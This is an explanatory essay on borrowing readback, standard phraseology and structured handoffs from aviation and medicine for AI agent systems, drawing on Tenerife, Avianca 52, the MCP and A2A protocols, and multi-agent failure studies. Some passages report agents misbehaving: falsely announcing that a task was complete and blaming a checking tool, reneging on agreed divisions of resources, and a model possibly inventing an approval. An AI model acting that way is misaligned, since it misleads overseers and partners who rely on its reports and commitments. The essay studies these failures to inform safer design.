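# Readback, standard phraseology and structured handoffs from aviation and medicine as templates for AI agents

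## How controllers, clinicians and AI agents pass on instructions and work

Pilots, air traffic controllers, doctors and nurses use readback, standard phraseology and structured handoffs so that a message leads to the action its sender meant. In a readback, the receiver repeats a message, or its critical parts, to the sender. Standard phraseology is a fixed set of words and sentence forms, each with one agreed meaning, that aviation authorities prescribe for radio messages. A handoff transfers unfinished work, with the information about it and the responsibility for it, from one party to another. Many hospitals give handoffs a set structure so that whoever takes over a patient learns what matters about that patient.

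AI programs now send each other instructions and half-finished work. The receiver may misunderstand a message and act on it before the sender finds out, a problem that aviation and medicine have worked on for decades. Some of their remedies may carry over to software almost unchanged, though others may depend on trained people at both ends.

### A radio exchange

An airliner with the call sign Northline 412 is flying level at 15,000 feet. The controller tells the crew, "Northline 412, descend and maintain one zero thousand." This is a clearance, a controller's permission for an aircraft to do something under stated conditions. The crew may leave 15,000 feet but must go no lower than 10,000. The wording is standard phraseology. "Maintain" means the crew must stay at that altitude once they reach it, and the controller says each digit separately.

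The pilot answers, "Descend and maintain one one thousand, Northline 412." Aviation rules list altitudes among the items that a pilot reads back. The pilot intends a verbatim readback, which repeats the sender's own words or values, but gets the altitude wrong. The controller listens to the readback, compares it with what she meant and corrects the difference: "Northline 412, negative, descend and maintain one zero thousand." These three steps make up the hearback. The pilot reads back the right altitude and begins the descent. If the controller had been busy with another aircraft and missed the error, the airliner would have levelled off at 11,000 feet, an altitude she might already have given to someone else.

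In medicine, "closed-loop communication" is the usual name for the full cycle of message, readback, hearback and confirmation or correction. The cycle is incomplete if nobody listens to the readback.

### A telephone call in SBAR form

A nurse on a surgical ward phones the doctor on call. She uses SBAR, a four-part format for clinical messages that hospitals adapted from the US Navy: situation, background, assessment, recommendation. For the situation, she gives her name and ward and says that Mr Hale in bed 12 has been short of breath for half an hour. The background is that he is 68 and had a hip replacement two days ago. Her assessment is that his oxygen level has dropped to 86 per cent and that he may have a blood clot in the lung. She ends with her recommendation, "I'd like you to come and see him now. Shall I start oxygen?"

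The doctor replies, "So this could be a clot, you need me at the bedside straight away, and you want oxygen running until I get there. Yes, start it." In this kind of readback, the receiver states in its own words what it takes the message to require. Unlike a word-for-word repetition, it shows the nurse that the doctor has understood the call as urgent and not as a point for the morning round. A verbatim readback is better for a drug dose, because the exact name and number matter.

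Fidelity is how closely people or agents follow a protocol as its designers intended. For example, a nurse who gives the situation and background, then waits for the doctor to guess the request, has used only half of the SBAR format (situation, background, assessment, recommendation).

### An orchestrator and a subagent

An agent is a language model that acts through software tools and can exchange messages with other models. Designers often arrange agents in tiers, with an orchestrator that divides a task and gives the parts to subagents. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-agent systems, calls this a hierarchical architecture and gives the example of ChatDev, where designer, coder and tester agents work under agents in management roles.

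Say a manager at an online shop asks an agent to fix double charges caused by a payment fault on Tuesday 13 October. Early in a long conversation, the manager mentions that wholesale customers have their own refund process and that the agent should leave their orders alone. The agent, acting as orchestrator, later writes to a subagent: "Find every order that we charged twice on 13 October between 09:00 and 11:30 UTC and prepare a refund of the second charge. Do not issue any refund above €200 until the finance lead has approved it." The second sentence of this message is a binding condition, a requirement that forbids an action until someone has taken another step, such as getting approval.

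The subagent searches the order database and returns 214 refunds, 31 of them for wholesale customers. It received the message exactly as sent, but the orchestrator had left out the instruction to exclude wholesale customers, and the subagent had nowhere else to find it.

The harness, the ordinary program code around a model, sits between the two models. It passes messages, runs tools and can enforce rules. The shop's engineers might have written a schema for refunds, which is a machine-checkable definition of the fields a message must contain and the values they may take. The harness would then reject a refund that had no amount. It could also refuse to pay out €350 until the database held an approval from the finance lead. Both checks are deterministic, meaning that ordinary code performs them and gives the same result each time for the same input. On the radio, the controller has to catch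 errors by listening. But neither check would have stopped the 31 wholesale refunds, since each had an order number and a plausible amount. Code could have caught them only if somebody had written the exclusion as a rule.

### Instructions and handoffs

The clearance to descend and the refund job are both instructions, not handoffs. In each case, the sender requests an action now but stays responsible for the wider situation. The controller still keeps other traffic away from the airliner, and the orchestrator still has to give the manager a result. The nurse's call was not a handoff either, because she continued to look after Mr Hale while the doctor took on a decision and a visit.

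A handoff also transfers responsibility. When Northline 412 nears the edge of the controller's airspace, she arranges for the next controller to take it and gives the crew the new frequency. From then on, the next controller has to notice if the aircraft drifts off course. On the ward, the handoff comes at eight in the morning, when the night doctor goes home. Many hospitals use I-PASS, a five-part format. The outgoing doctor grades how ill the patient is, summarises the case, gives an action list of tasks still to do, and adds contingency plans for what might go wrong. The fifth part, the synthesis, falls to the doctor taking over. For Mr Hale, the action list might include checking a scan result due at nine, and the contingency plan might be to call intensive care if his blood pressure falls. In the synthesis, the day doctor reads the case back in their own words.

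Instructions and handoffs between AI agents are easy to confuse, because each is a block of text that ends up in another model's input. Rosenberg and Jennings (2026) borrow vocabulary from call centres in *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*, a work-in-progress draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. In a blind transfer, which is a handoff, the first agent passes the user on to another agent, perhaps with a transcript, and has no access to the conversation afterwards. In a sidebar, which is an instruction, the first agent asks another agent a question out of the user's sight and then carries on serving the user. Their example is a travel-booking agent that asks a travel-blog agent where people from New York like to go for a spring beach holiday.

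Their draft also describes a conference, in which both agents stay in the conversation and each has to decide from the user's words whether to reply. In a conference, the designer needs to decide separately which agent finishes the job. A useful test is to ask who must act if something unexpected happens next.

Responsibility can also get lost without any transfer. In another of Rosenberg and Jennings' examples, an IT support agent asks a personnel agent to get a new hire approved. The head of personnel may have to agree, and approval can take any length of time. Meanwhile, a failure or a dropped connection may erase the IT agent's record that it is waiting for an answer. The draft therefore calls for a way to list the tasks still pending with another agent.

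### How agents differ as correspondents

Many aircraft share one radio frequency, and two people who transmit at once block each other. Static or an unfamiliar accent can also make a listener mistake one number for another. Telephone calls to a busy ward are noisy too, and some drug names sound alike. Text between AI agents normally arrives exactly as it was sent, so a check that only compares the text sent with the text received will seldom find an error.

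The receiver's background is a bigger difference. A pilot has charts, years of training in what a normal descent looks like, and the other conversations on the frequency. The doctor can open Mr Hale's record or walk to his bed. A subagent has what its model learned in training, the tools that the harness gives it, and the message. It may have none of the history behind that message. Rosenberg and Jennings illustrate the problem with a user who hesitated between flying to Los Angeles from Philadelphia and from New York, then settled on New York. A flight-booking agent that receives only the decision will book the New York flight. One that also receives the transcript can point out that summer fares from New York are higher and that Philadelphia might have been the better choice.

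An agent can't always be sent the whole history, because every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, called its context window. When a history outgrows that limit, the harness commonly has a model write a summary and continues from there. A summary of the refund job might keep the €200 threshold but lose the name of the person who has to approve. It might also shorten "do not issue until the finance lead has approved" to "approval pending", which reads like a progress note. An agent that continues from such a summary depends on the handoff as the day doctor does at eight in the morning, even if it is continuing its own work. The day doctor can ring the night doctor about missing details, but the agent can recover them only if the harness has kept the full log and lets the agent search it.

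An orchestrator and its subagent may also run the same model. A controller and a pilot have different training and different instruments, so each has some chance of noticing what the other has missed. Two runs of one model may well settle on the same reading of an ambiguous sentence, even if the user meant something else, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either has the task right.

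A message confirming an approval can look the same whether or not the approval was given. When a subagent receives the line "The finance lead has approved," the orchestrator may be relaying a real approval, or its model may have produced the sentence in error. Rosenberg and Jennings raise this problem for approvals that one agent relays from a user to another agent, and want cryptographic proof that the approval came from the person. In the refund case, the harness could look for the approval in the database and ignore the sentence.

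### What MCP and A2A standardise

Two open protocols cover parts of these exchanges. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) governs how an agent uses tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) governs how one agent delegates work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) makes the same distinction but notes that in practice one server often does both. The current MCP specification dates from 28 July 2026, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) sets a target of 30 March 2027 for the next. A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) lists 1.0.1 as the stable version in November and 1.1 as a release candidate.

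Together, the protocols standardise transport (how a request travels), discovery (how a program finds available tools or agents) and task status (how far a job has got). They leave the meaning of the job mostly to free text, including its conditions and any history the receiver needs.

In A2A, the agent that wants something done is called the client. It finds another agent through that agent's card, a file that lists the agent's skills, where to reach it and how to log in. The agent's operator usually publishes the card at a fixed web address. After reading the card, the client sends a message, and the other agent either answers directly or opens a task with its own identifier. A task is always in one of a few named states, such as submitted, working, input required, completed, failed or rejected. The client cannot see the other agent's tools, memory or plan, whereas a controller can watch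 on radar whether the airliner is actually descending.

The job itself can be a single line of text, such as "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls" in Ghumare's sample code. The message containing it also has an identifier, a sender role and fields that tie it to a conversation and a task. A message may also carry structured data, so two teams can agree on their own schema. MCP goes further by having whoever writes a tool supply a schema for its inputs, but if the tool passes work to another agent, that schema may have only one text field for the job. By default, an MCP client also waits for a tool call to finish. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Handle Long-Running MCP Tool Calls with the Tasks Extension* describes an optional addition that lets the client check on longer work.

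Neither protocol requires the receiver to state its understanding of the job before it starts. A2A's "input required" state lets an agent stop and ask for missing information, but this helps only if the agent can tell from the message that something is missing. The subagent with the refund job had no sign of this. The "completed" state means that the other agent has finished, but the client still has to judge whether the result is what it wanted.

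Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, found two further gaps when they put three of their assistant's specialist agents behind A2A. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, they report that the protocol does not carry the identity of the person who asked the question, or enough about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. They would still choose A2A again.

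## Working out which kind of misunderstanding to guard against

Even if the subagent had repeated the refund job back word for word, it would still have prepared refunds for the 31 wholesale orders, because the orchestrator had left the exclusion out of its message. Readbacks, fixed wording and handoff formats each catch some errors and miss others. Adding readbacks to a system that mainly suffers from omissions makes exchanges longer and leaves the results much the same, so it helps to find out first which errors are occurring.

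### Six kinds of error

The simplest error is a wrong value, as when the controller says 10,000 feet and the pilot takes down 11,000. An omission happens when the sender has a fact the receiver needs but leaves it out, as the orchestrator did with the wholesale customers.

Sometimes the listener hears every word correctly but understands the message differently from the speaker. *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) quotes a controller who was handling more than 17 aircraft and told a pilot to turn to a heading of 270 degrees. The pilot replied, "OK, leaving 310 for 270." The controller assumed that both numbers were headings. The pilot meant altitudes of 31,000 and 27,000 feet, and descended too close to another aircraft.

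The receiver can also mistake information, or even a refusal, for permission. In another report that Cardosi and colleagues quote, a crew asked to fly straight to a navigation beacon. The controller said "unable" and one pilot heard "when able". The other pilot replied with only the flight number, so the controller had no chance to notice the mistake.

Sometimes one party acts as though the other had told it something, or keeps quiet because it believes the other already knows. No message was sent, so there is nothing to inspect. In other cases, someone may notice that something is off but not press the point. Cardosi and colleagues found crews in which one pilot doubted what the other thought he had heard, but the crew acknowledged the instruction without reading it back.

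### The Tenerife collision

Several of these errors can occur within a minute of each other. On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s, KLM flight 4805 and Pan American flight 1736, collided on the runway at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife. The collision killed 583 people and remains the deadliest accident in aviation history. Both aircraft had been diverted there by a bomb at Las Palmas, on the neighbouring island of Gran Canaria. Parked airliners blocked the taxiway, so both had to taxi along the runway. KLM went first, to turn round at the far end and take off. Pan Am followed and was supposed to turn off on the way. Low cloud hid both aircraft from the tower. Cockpit recorders preserved the conversation, and *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a study of the accident by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, includes a transcript with times.

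The controller told Pan Am to leave the runway at the third exit on the left. The captain thought he had heard "first", so his copilot asked again and got the answer, "The third one, sir, one, two, three, third, third one." This confirmed the number, but about a minute before the collision the crew were still debating which exit the controller counted as the third. They never asked, and they taxied past the exit where the controller expected them to turn.

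KLM had meanwhile reached the end of the runway. At this point a crew needs both a route clearance for the flight path after take-off and a separate clearance to take off. At 17:05:41 the copilot warned the captain, "Wait a minute, we don't have an ATC clearance." The captain said he knew and told him to ask for it. The copilot radioed that KLM was ready for take-off and waiting for its clearance, covering both permissions in one sentence.

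The controller replied with the route only. KLM was "cleared to the Papa beacon" and was to climb to 9,000 feet and turn right "after takeoff". The message contained the words "cleared" and "takeoff" but no permission to take off. Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation concluded in the *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) that the captain decided to go as soon as he heard it. He may have mistaken the route clearance for permission to take off, or he may have assumed he had a separate take-off clearance that nobody had sent, and no one aboard the KLM aircraft survived to say which.

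The copilot read the route back correctly. (The controller had called the flight "8705" instead of 4805, but nobody corrected the error and it did no harm.) Then the copilot added, "we're now at takeoff." The captain had released the brakes while the copilot was still speaking. The copilot seems to have meant that they were taking off, but the controller took it to mean that the KLM plane was in position and waiting. It would be unfair to blame inattention, because when the Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first played the tower tape together, hardly any of them understood the phrase either, even though they knew about the collision.

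At 17:06:18 the controller answered, "Okay." Two seconds later he added, "Stand by for takeoff ... I will call you." The Pan Am crew, uneasy about what they had just heard, transmitted at the same time to say that they were still taxiing down the runway. The two transmissions interfered, and the KLM crew heard a shrill whistle over both for three or four seconds. The Spanish inquiry called the "Okay" incorrect but irrelevant, because the take-off had begun about six and a half seconds earlier. The word could not have influenced the decision to start, but it may have affected the chance of stopping, since it was the only part of the controller's answer that came through clearly. The controller then spoke to Pan Am, although the transcript has no acknowledgement from KLM of the order to stand by.

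The controller asked Pan Am to report when it had left the runway, and Pan Am said it would. Both messages were audible in the KLM cockpit. The flight engineer asked, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain didn't catch the question, so the engineer asked again, "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" The captain answered emphatically, "Oh, yes." Neither the engineer nor the copilot objected further. Investigators thought this was perhaps because of the captain's great prestige. The aircraft collided about 13 seconds later.

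The readback could not have prevented this. It confirmed a route that both sides already had right, and permission to take off was in neither the clearance nor the readback, so comparing the two would not have shown it was missing. The captain also moved before the controller could respond, and closed-loop communication protects people only if the receiver waits for the sender to check the readback. The only useful warning in the copilot's transmission was a phrase he added himself, and it was ambiguous. Aviation authorities later tightened the rules on the word "take-off".

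Language only partly explains the accident. The inquiry named four of the captain's actions as the fundamental cause: he took off without clearance, did not obey the instruction to stand by, did not stop when Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway, and assured his flight engineer that the runway was clear. It listed "inadequate language" among the contributing factors, below the captain's growing tension, which came first.

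The captain had reasons to hurry. Dutch captains had recently lost their discretion to extend a crew's working day, and could face prosecution if they exceeded the limit. The new limit was too complicated for a crew to calculate in the cockpit, so during the wait he had radioed his company in Amsterdam, and learned that he would probably be within it if he left by a certain time. He had taken on 55,500 litres of fuel for a 25-minute flight, apparently to avoid a queue at Las Palmas. Visibility on the runway had dropped from 2–3 kilometres to 300 metres in 12 minutes, and a little more cloud would have kept him on the ground. The investigators thought he seemed "a little absent" from what people were saying in the cockpit.

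Clearer words would have helped the controller more than the captain. If the copilot had said "we are taking off", the controller would have had almost 30 seconds to order a stop before the collision, but the captain would still have released the brakes. Better wording makes an unauthorised action easier to notice, but preventing one requires something that blocks the action until permission has been given.

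### What pilots and controllers report

One accident cannot show how common each error is. The usual source for that is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American pilots and controllers voluntarily report incidents, often their own mistakes.

*Information Transfer Problems in the Aviation System* (Billings and Cheaney, 1981) contains the broadest count. Experienced aviation staff screened 12,373 consecutive reports from 1978 to 1980 and found a problem with passing on information in 73 per cent of them. In 37 per cent of the 10,815 problems they recorded, nobody had sent the message. In another 37 per cent the message was inaccurate, incomplete, ambiguous or garbled. In 13 per cent it was correct but came at the wrong time, and in 11 per cent the receiver missed or misunderstood it. Equipment failure accounted for 3 per cent. The information nearly always existed, but often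 the person who had it didn't think it necessary to pass it on.

These figures suggest that readbacks alone won't fix communication, since a receiver can't read back a message that never came. Information also went missing in handoffs. Billings and Cheaney include a study of 52 incidents in which one controller took over a position from another. The briefing was inaccurate in 26, incomplete in 21 and absent in five. In nearly half of the incomplete briefings, the outgoing controller had forgotten something. One supervisor pulled out a controller's headset plug and said that he needed no briefing.

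Cardosi and colleagues studied only spoken exchanges between pilots and controllers and found a different mix of errors. They counted 407 errors in 386 reports from 1991 to 1996. In 47 per cent, the pilot read the clearance back wrongly and the controller missed it, and in 25 per cent the pilot gave no readback. A further 18 per cent were "hearback type II" errors. In most of these, the pilot correctly repeated a clearance that the controller had given by mistake, and the controller didn't notice the mistake. In the few others, the pilot announced an intention that should have alarmed the controller, as "we're now at takeoff" should have done.

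People also hear what they expect to hear. Pilot expectation was a factor in 13 per cent of these reports, second only to similar call signs at 15 per cent. *Air-ground Communication Safety Study* (van Es, 2004) describes an incident in which a controller told a crew that had just landed to hold short of a parallel runway. The copilot read back the instruction he usually got at that point, "Cleared to cross". Another call drowned out his readback in the tower, and an aircraft taking off on the parallel runway missed theirs by less than 100 feet. The Flight Safety Foundation (1995) judged that errors arising from language and from how the mind processes speech are harder to cure than lapses that training or discipline can correct.

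Van Es sorted 444 incidents relevant to Europe from 2002 and 2003. Uncorrected readback errors were again the largest named group, at 31 per cent, followed by loss of contact at 20 per cent and faulty equipment at 18 per cent. Missing readbacks made up only 3 per cent. That figure is not evidence that pilots had learned to read back since the 1990s, because Cardosi and colleagues had excluded equipment faults from the start, and van Es drew on airline and mandatory reporting systems as well as confidential ones. Definitions can change the overall figure just as much. *Air-ground information transfer in the National Airspace System*, which covers more than 14,000 American reports from 1985 and 1986, found information problems in one report out of four, compared with 73 per cent a few years earlier, but it counted only exchanges between aircraft and controllers.

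A more basic limit of voluntary reports is that people seldom report an error that someone corrected on the spot. Cardosi and colleagues note that in recordings of ordinary radio traffic, pilots made fewer readback errors with altitudes than with any other kind of information. Yet altitudes were involved in 47 per cent of the readback errors in the incident reports, because a wrong altitude is dangerous enough for people to report. The reports also depend on one person's memory, and American pilots who file them gain limited immunity from penalties. They are useful for learning how exchanges go wrong, but they are a poor measure of how often this happens.

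### How teams of AI agents fail

Researchers who study AI agents don't have to rely on submitted reports, because the harness can record every message. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of agent teams in seven software frameworks. They worked out their categories on 150 of the records with expert annotators, whose labels agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also built a language-model judge to label records at scale. They identified 14 kinds of failure and grouped them under system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the work.

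According to Meiklejohn's summary in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026), the frameworks failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks. The most common failures were repeating a step (15.7 per cent), acting at odds with the agent's own reasoning (13.2 per cent) and not knowing when to stop (12.4 per cent). A readback at the start of the job would do little about the first two, since an agent can restate a task perfectly and still do a step twice. The third may well be an omission, where nobody told the agent what counts as finished. If so, a handoff format with a required field for that would help. Meiklejohn also notes that teams with an explicit verifier failed less often.

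*PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, November 2026) looks more directly at understanding between two agents. It gave pairs of agents four kinds of puzzle in which each agent had something the other lacked. In one, an agent that could see a map but not move had to direct a partner that could move but not see the map. In another, one agent described abstract figures for its partner to put in the right order. The pairs solved 60.5 per cent of 400 puzzles within the limit of 30 turns, ranging from 80 per cent when they compared two versions of a scene to 34 per cent with the abstract figures. Both agents ran GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have long overtaken, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current systems.

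GPT-4o also acted as the judge, identifying 1,621 separate failures in the transcripts. The largest group, 34.7 per cent, were verification failures, in which the agents lost track of the state of the task or declared it finished too early. In one case, a checking tool reported one remaining difference between two grids, but both agents announced that the grids matched perfectly and blamed the tool. Another 17.4 per cent were failures of grounding, the work two parties do to establish that they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. These failures came from vague or redundant messages, such as one that described missing objects as "some items near the towel".

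Verification errors were the most frequent failure, but ignoring feedback distinguished failed conversations from successful ones far better. Feedback was ignored in 78.5 per cent of failed conversations and 21.5 per cent of successful ones. Verification errors occurred in 70.3 per cent of failed conversations and 89.3 per cent of successful ones, perhaps because pairs that checked more often also had more chances to check badly. These errors did predict failure once Hernandez and Wilson allowed for the other errors and the type of puzzle. A designer who counts errors in a log should therefore also count them in the jobs that went well.

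In a further 200 puzzles, Hernandez and Wilson added six instructions to the agents' prompts, including one to confirm shared understanding before proceeding. The success rate rose to 70.5 per cent. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but because all six instructions were added at once, the experiment can't show how much the instruction to confirm understanding contributed.

Missing information is an obvious possible cause when agents fail to coordinate. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) tested how much of the failure it explains. Two agents shared a limited stock of materials such as wood and stone. Each had private projects that earned points, such as one worth 50 points that required three units of wood and two of stone. Each agent could send up to five messages before both placed their orders at the same time. If the combined orders exceeded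 the stock of any material, neither agent earned anything. The experiment consisted of 720 four-round games, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in every pairing. Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that each model could solve alone when it had all the information.

When the agents' goals conflicted most, pairs that could talk earned 63.2 per cent of the best possible joint score, compared with 18.0 per cent for silent pairs. In another 120 games, Yao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash each other's complete project lists before the conversation began. A language-model judge then found mistaken beliefs about the partner in 1.0 per cent of rounds, down from 37.5 per cent, and the joint score rose from 79.6 to 85.3 per cent of the maximum. But the pair reached the best possible outcome in 50.0 per cent of rounds, compared with 52.9 per cent without the lists,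 and were twice as likely to stick to a poor division of the materials from one round to the next.

Broken agreements hardly changed either, at 13.8 per cent of rounds against 14.8 per cent. In some of these cases, an agent proposed a division, its partner accepted, and the first agent then worked out a fresh order in its private notes without mentioning its own proposal. A readback would have passed, because both agents had stated the agreement correctly. This failure fits none of the six kinds of error, since both agents understood the agreement and one simply didn't act on it. These results call for caution because the judge agreed only moderately with human annotators. Some of the broken agreements may also reflect self-interest rather than forgetfulness, since an agent in this game can gain by going back on its word. A subagent preparing refunds has no such incentive, though it could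 still lose track of a condition it had accepted.

Agents also fail to press their doubts. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which several agents answered the same question, read each other's answers and revised their own. They analysed 3,211 debates that went past the first round and ended in a wrong answer. In 94.9 per cent of these, the group failed to recover from an error or take up a correction, and often a minority with the right answer gave way. The failures tended to start in the second round, when the agents first saw the others' answers.

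Their comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative, because 91.2 per cent of those contained errors too. Faulty reasoning was equally common in both groups, at 35 per cent, but a wrong framing of the question that persisted through the debate appeared in 60 per cent of the failures and 8 per cent of the successes. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and correct minorities gave way more often in the larger teams. Giving the agents a search tool, however, cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Pitre and colleagues used open-weight models, some of them very small, and they studied debates rather than delegated jobs, in which the subagent may be the only one looking at the problem. Still, the same pattern of a correct minority giving way appears in the case of the KLM flight engineer and in *PARLEY*, where some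 agents dropped a correct position as soon as their partner disagreed.

### Which practice could catch which error

A broken agreement needs a separate line alongside the six kinds of error, because the remedy is to check the action rather than the message. A single incident may call for more than one practice. At Tenerife, a fixed phrase for "we are taking off" and a rule against moving without a take-off clearance would have worked at different moments.

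| Error | Example | Practice that could catch it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value received | 11,000 feet for 10,000 | Verbatim readback with hearback; between agents, a deterministic check against the original message | The sender gave the wrong value and doesn't notice it in the readback |
| Item omitted | No mention of wholesale customers in the refund job | Handoff format or schema with required fields; access to the full history | Nobody foresaw the item, so it has no field |
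| Words understood differently | "At takeoff"; 270 as a heading or an altitude | Standard phraseology; units in the schema; readback in own words | Both parties share the same wrong reading, or the restatement is itself ambiguous |
| Status mistaken | A route clearance taken as permission to take off | Separate message types for information, requests and permissions; a binding condition that the harness enforces | The recorded permission is itself wrong |
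| Message assumed but never sent | A warning that a controller thought unnecessary | A rule that silence never counts as permission; a list of messages due, with deadlines | Nobody knows that a message is due |
| Doubt noticed but not pressed | The flight engineer's question | Training to challenge a superior; a right for any party to halt the action until someone has checked the facts | The person under challenge settles the question by assertion |
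| Agreement not carried out | An agent orders more than the share it agreed to | Deterministic check of the action against the recorded agreement | The agreement exists only in free text |

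## Fixing the words: standard phraseology and set message types

The controller at Tenerife answered the KLM crew with "Okay", which can mean "I heard you", "I agree" or "carry on". Standard phraseology uses separate words for such meanings, so the listener doesn't have to guess. Aviation later went further with coded text messages that allow only certain replies. Schemas for AI agents work in much the same way.

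### How phraseology works

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the general rules for radio speech in *Aeronautical Telecommunications* (2016), better known as Annex 10. A companion document, PANS-ATM, contains many of the phrases for particular situations, and ICAO's *Manual of Radiotelephony* (2007) gives examples from both. Pilots and controllers must use standard phrases, and may use plain language only when no standard phrase will do.

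The words for replying are the clearest example of fixed meanings. "Roger" means "I have received all of your last transmission" and nothing more, and ICAO forbids it as the answer to a question that needs a yes, a no or a readback. "Wilco", short for "will comply", means that the speaker has understood the message and will act on it. "Unable" means that the speaker cannot comply, and a reason normally follows. "Standby" means "wait", and ICAO notes that it is neither an approval nor a denial.

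Some standard words have more than one meaning. "Negative" can mean "no", "permission not granted", "that is not correct" or "not capable". This is probably tolerable, because none of the four gives the listener permission to do anything. "Cleared" is riskier. It means "authorized to proceed under the conditions specified", and controllers use it for routes, take-offs and landings, so the listener needs the words that follow to know what is authorized.

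Messages also have a fixed order. The speaker names the station they are calling, then gives their own call sign, then the text: "New York Radio, Swissair one one zero, request..." Everyone else on a shared frequency knows from the first words that the message isn't for them.

Pilots and controllers say most numbers digit by digit, so a heading of 080 degrees becomes "zero eight zero". Round hundreds and thousands are an exception, so 12,000 feet is "one two thousand". ICAO also prescribes pronunciations, such as "tree" for 3, "fife" for 5 and "niner" for 9. It recommends speaking at no more than 100 words a minute, with a slight pause before and after a number.

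The standard alphabet for spelling out letters begins Alfa, Bravo, Charlie. Researchers tested candidate words on speakers of many languages before the present list came into use in 1956. The list spells "Alfa" with an "f" because not every language pronounces "ph" as "f". ICAO accepts two pronunciations of "Charlie" and two of "Uniform".

### What came before Tenerife and what came after

Standard radio procedures are much older than the 1977 accident. ICAO's council adopted the first version of Annex 10 in May 1949. An amendment that applied from August 1967 set out more precisely how pilots and controllers should speak to each other directly. The US FAA created a glossary for pilots and controllers in the early 1970s, according to EBSCO's *Air Flight Communication*. Standard wording was therefore available to the KLM copilot when he used the nonstandard phrase "we're now at takeoff."

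The rule people most often connect with the accident restricts the word "take-off". Pilots and controllers now use it only when a controller clears an aircraft for take-off or cancels that clearance. At other times they say "departure" or "airborne", so a waiting crew reports "ready for departure". The Spanish inquiry had recommended keeping "take-off" out of route clearances.

The restriction came after Tenerife, but its exact date is uncertain. The amendment table in Annex 10 lists "new and revised radiotelephony procedures" from 7 June 1984, the first general revision of radio speech after the accident. The table doesn't list the individual words, and the take-off phrases belong to PANS-ATM, so Annex 10 can't establish whether the restriction took one year or seven.

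Later revisions are easier to date. New rules for numbers were introduced in October 1987, November 1995 and November 2018. A wider revision of speech and phraseology took effect in November 2001, and a revision on how to reply took effect in November 2007.

Pilots and controllers used to say "affirmative" for "yes", but it ends the same way as "negative", so a listener on a bad line might catch only the shared ending. ICAO shortened it to "affirm". *Subtle Changes That Could Go Unnoticed*, from Malta's accident investigation bureau (BAAI), dates the change to 2007. That date is doubtful, because the paper places the change in the fifth edition of PANS-ATM, which had reached its sixteenth edition by 2016. The paper also describes how controllers stopped using "go ahead" to invite a pilot to speak, because a pilot who had just asked to cross a runway could take it as permission. Controllers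 now repeat the aircraft's call sign instead.

### Avianca flight 52

Reserved words protect people only if the person in trouble says them. Annex 10 gives first priority to distress messages, which begin with "Mayday", and second priority to urgency messages, which begin with "Pan, pan". The crew of Avianca flight 52 used neither signal on 25 January 1990.

A Boeing 707 was flying from Colombia to John F. Kennedy airport in New York. Bad weather had backed up traffic along the coast, and controllers kept the plane circling for well over an hour in total. Its first attempt to land failed. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1990), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that at 21:24:07, as the crew lined up for a second attempt, they told the tower, "we're running out of fuel". About ten minutes later the plane crashed in Cove Neck, Long Island. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation*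 (1991) reports that 73 of the 158 people on board died.

The captain had told his copilot to say that they had an emergency. The copilot reported that they were running low on fuel but didn't use the word "emergency". Any aircraft that has circled for an hour is running low on fuel to some degree, so the controller still had to judge how low. When a controller asked whether they had enough fuel for a longer route back to the runway, the copilot answered that he guessed so.

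Controllers said they had not let the aircraft land immediately because its crew never used the words "fuel emergency". *New Disclosure Avianca Crash* (1990), a press report on the investigation, also reports evidence from another Avianca captain, who said the airline did not train crews to use specific words when they needed priority because they were low on fuel.

The NTSB's accident report, *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991), examined far more than this one exchange, including fuel planning and how controllers managed the queue of arrivals. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the crew's failure to manage their fuel adequately and to tell controllers that they had a fuel emergency. The contributing factors included the lack of standard terms for minimum and emergency fuel. ICAO introduced "minimum fuel" and "Mayday fuel" in 2012.

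The accident shows a drawback of reserved words. Once "emergency" has a special status, a listener may take its absence to mean that the situation is not too serious. Without that convention, "we're running out of fuel" might have sounded more alarming. The FAA's *Radio Communications Phraseology and Techniques* advises pilots to use whatever words are necessary when the standard ones are not adequate, but a listener who waits for the reserved word may discount plain words.

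### How well people keep to the wording, and whether it helps

In ordinary traffic, pilots and controllers often depart from the official wording. O. Veronika Prinzo of the FAA's Civil Aeromedical Institute analysed nine hours of recordings from three American approach control facilities. She divided the speech into elements, such as a call sign or an altitude instruction, and compared each with the official American wording. She found at least one error in 40 per cent of 6,300 controller elements and 59 per cent of 5,900 pilot elements (Koenig, 1997, *Excess Words, Partial Readbacks Score High in Analysis of Pilot-ATC Communication Errors*).

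Most of these were errors of form. A controller who said "say your speed" instead of "say airspeed" made two errors, an extra word and a substitution. Controllers often left out "point" when they read out a radio frequency (the American rules use "point" where ICAO uses "decimal"). The American phraseology rules did not bind pilots, so the 59 per cent figure does not measure rule-breaking among them.

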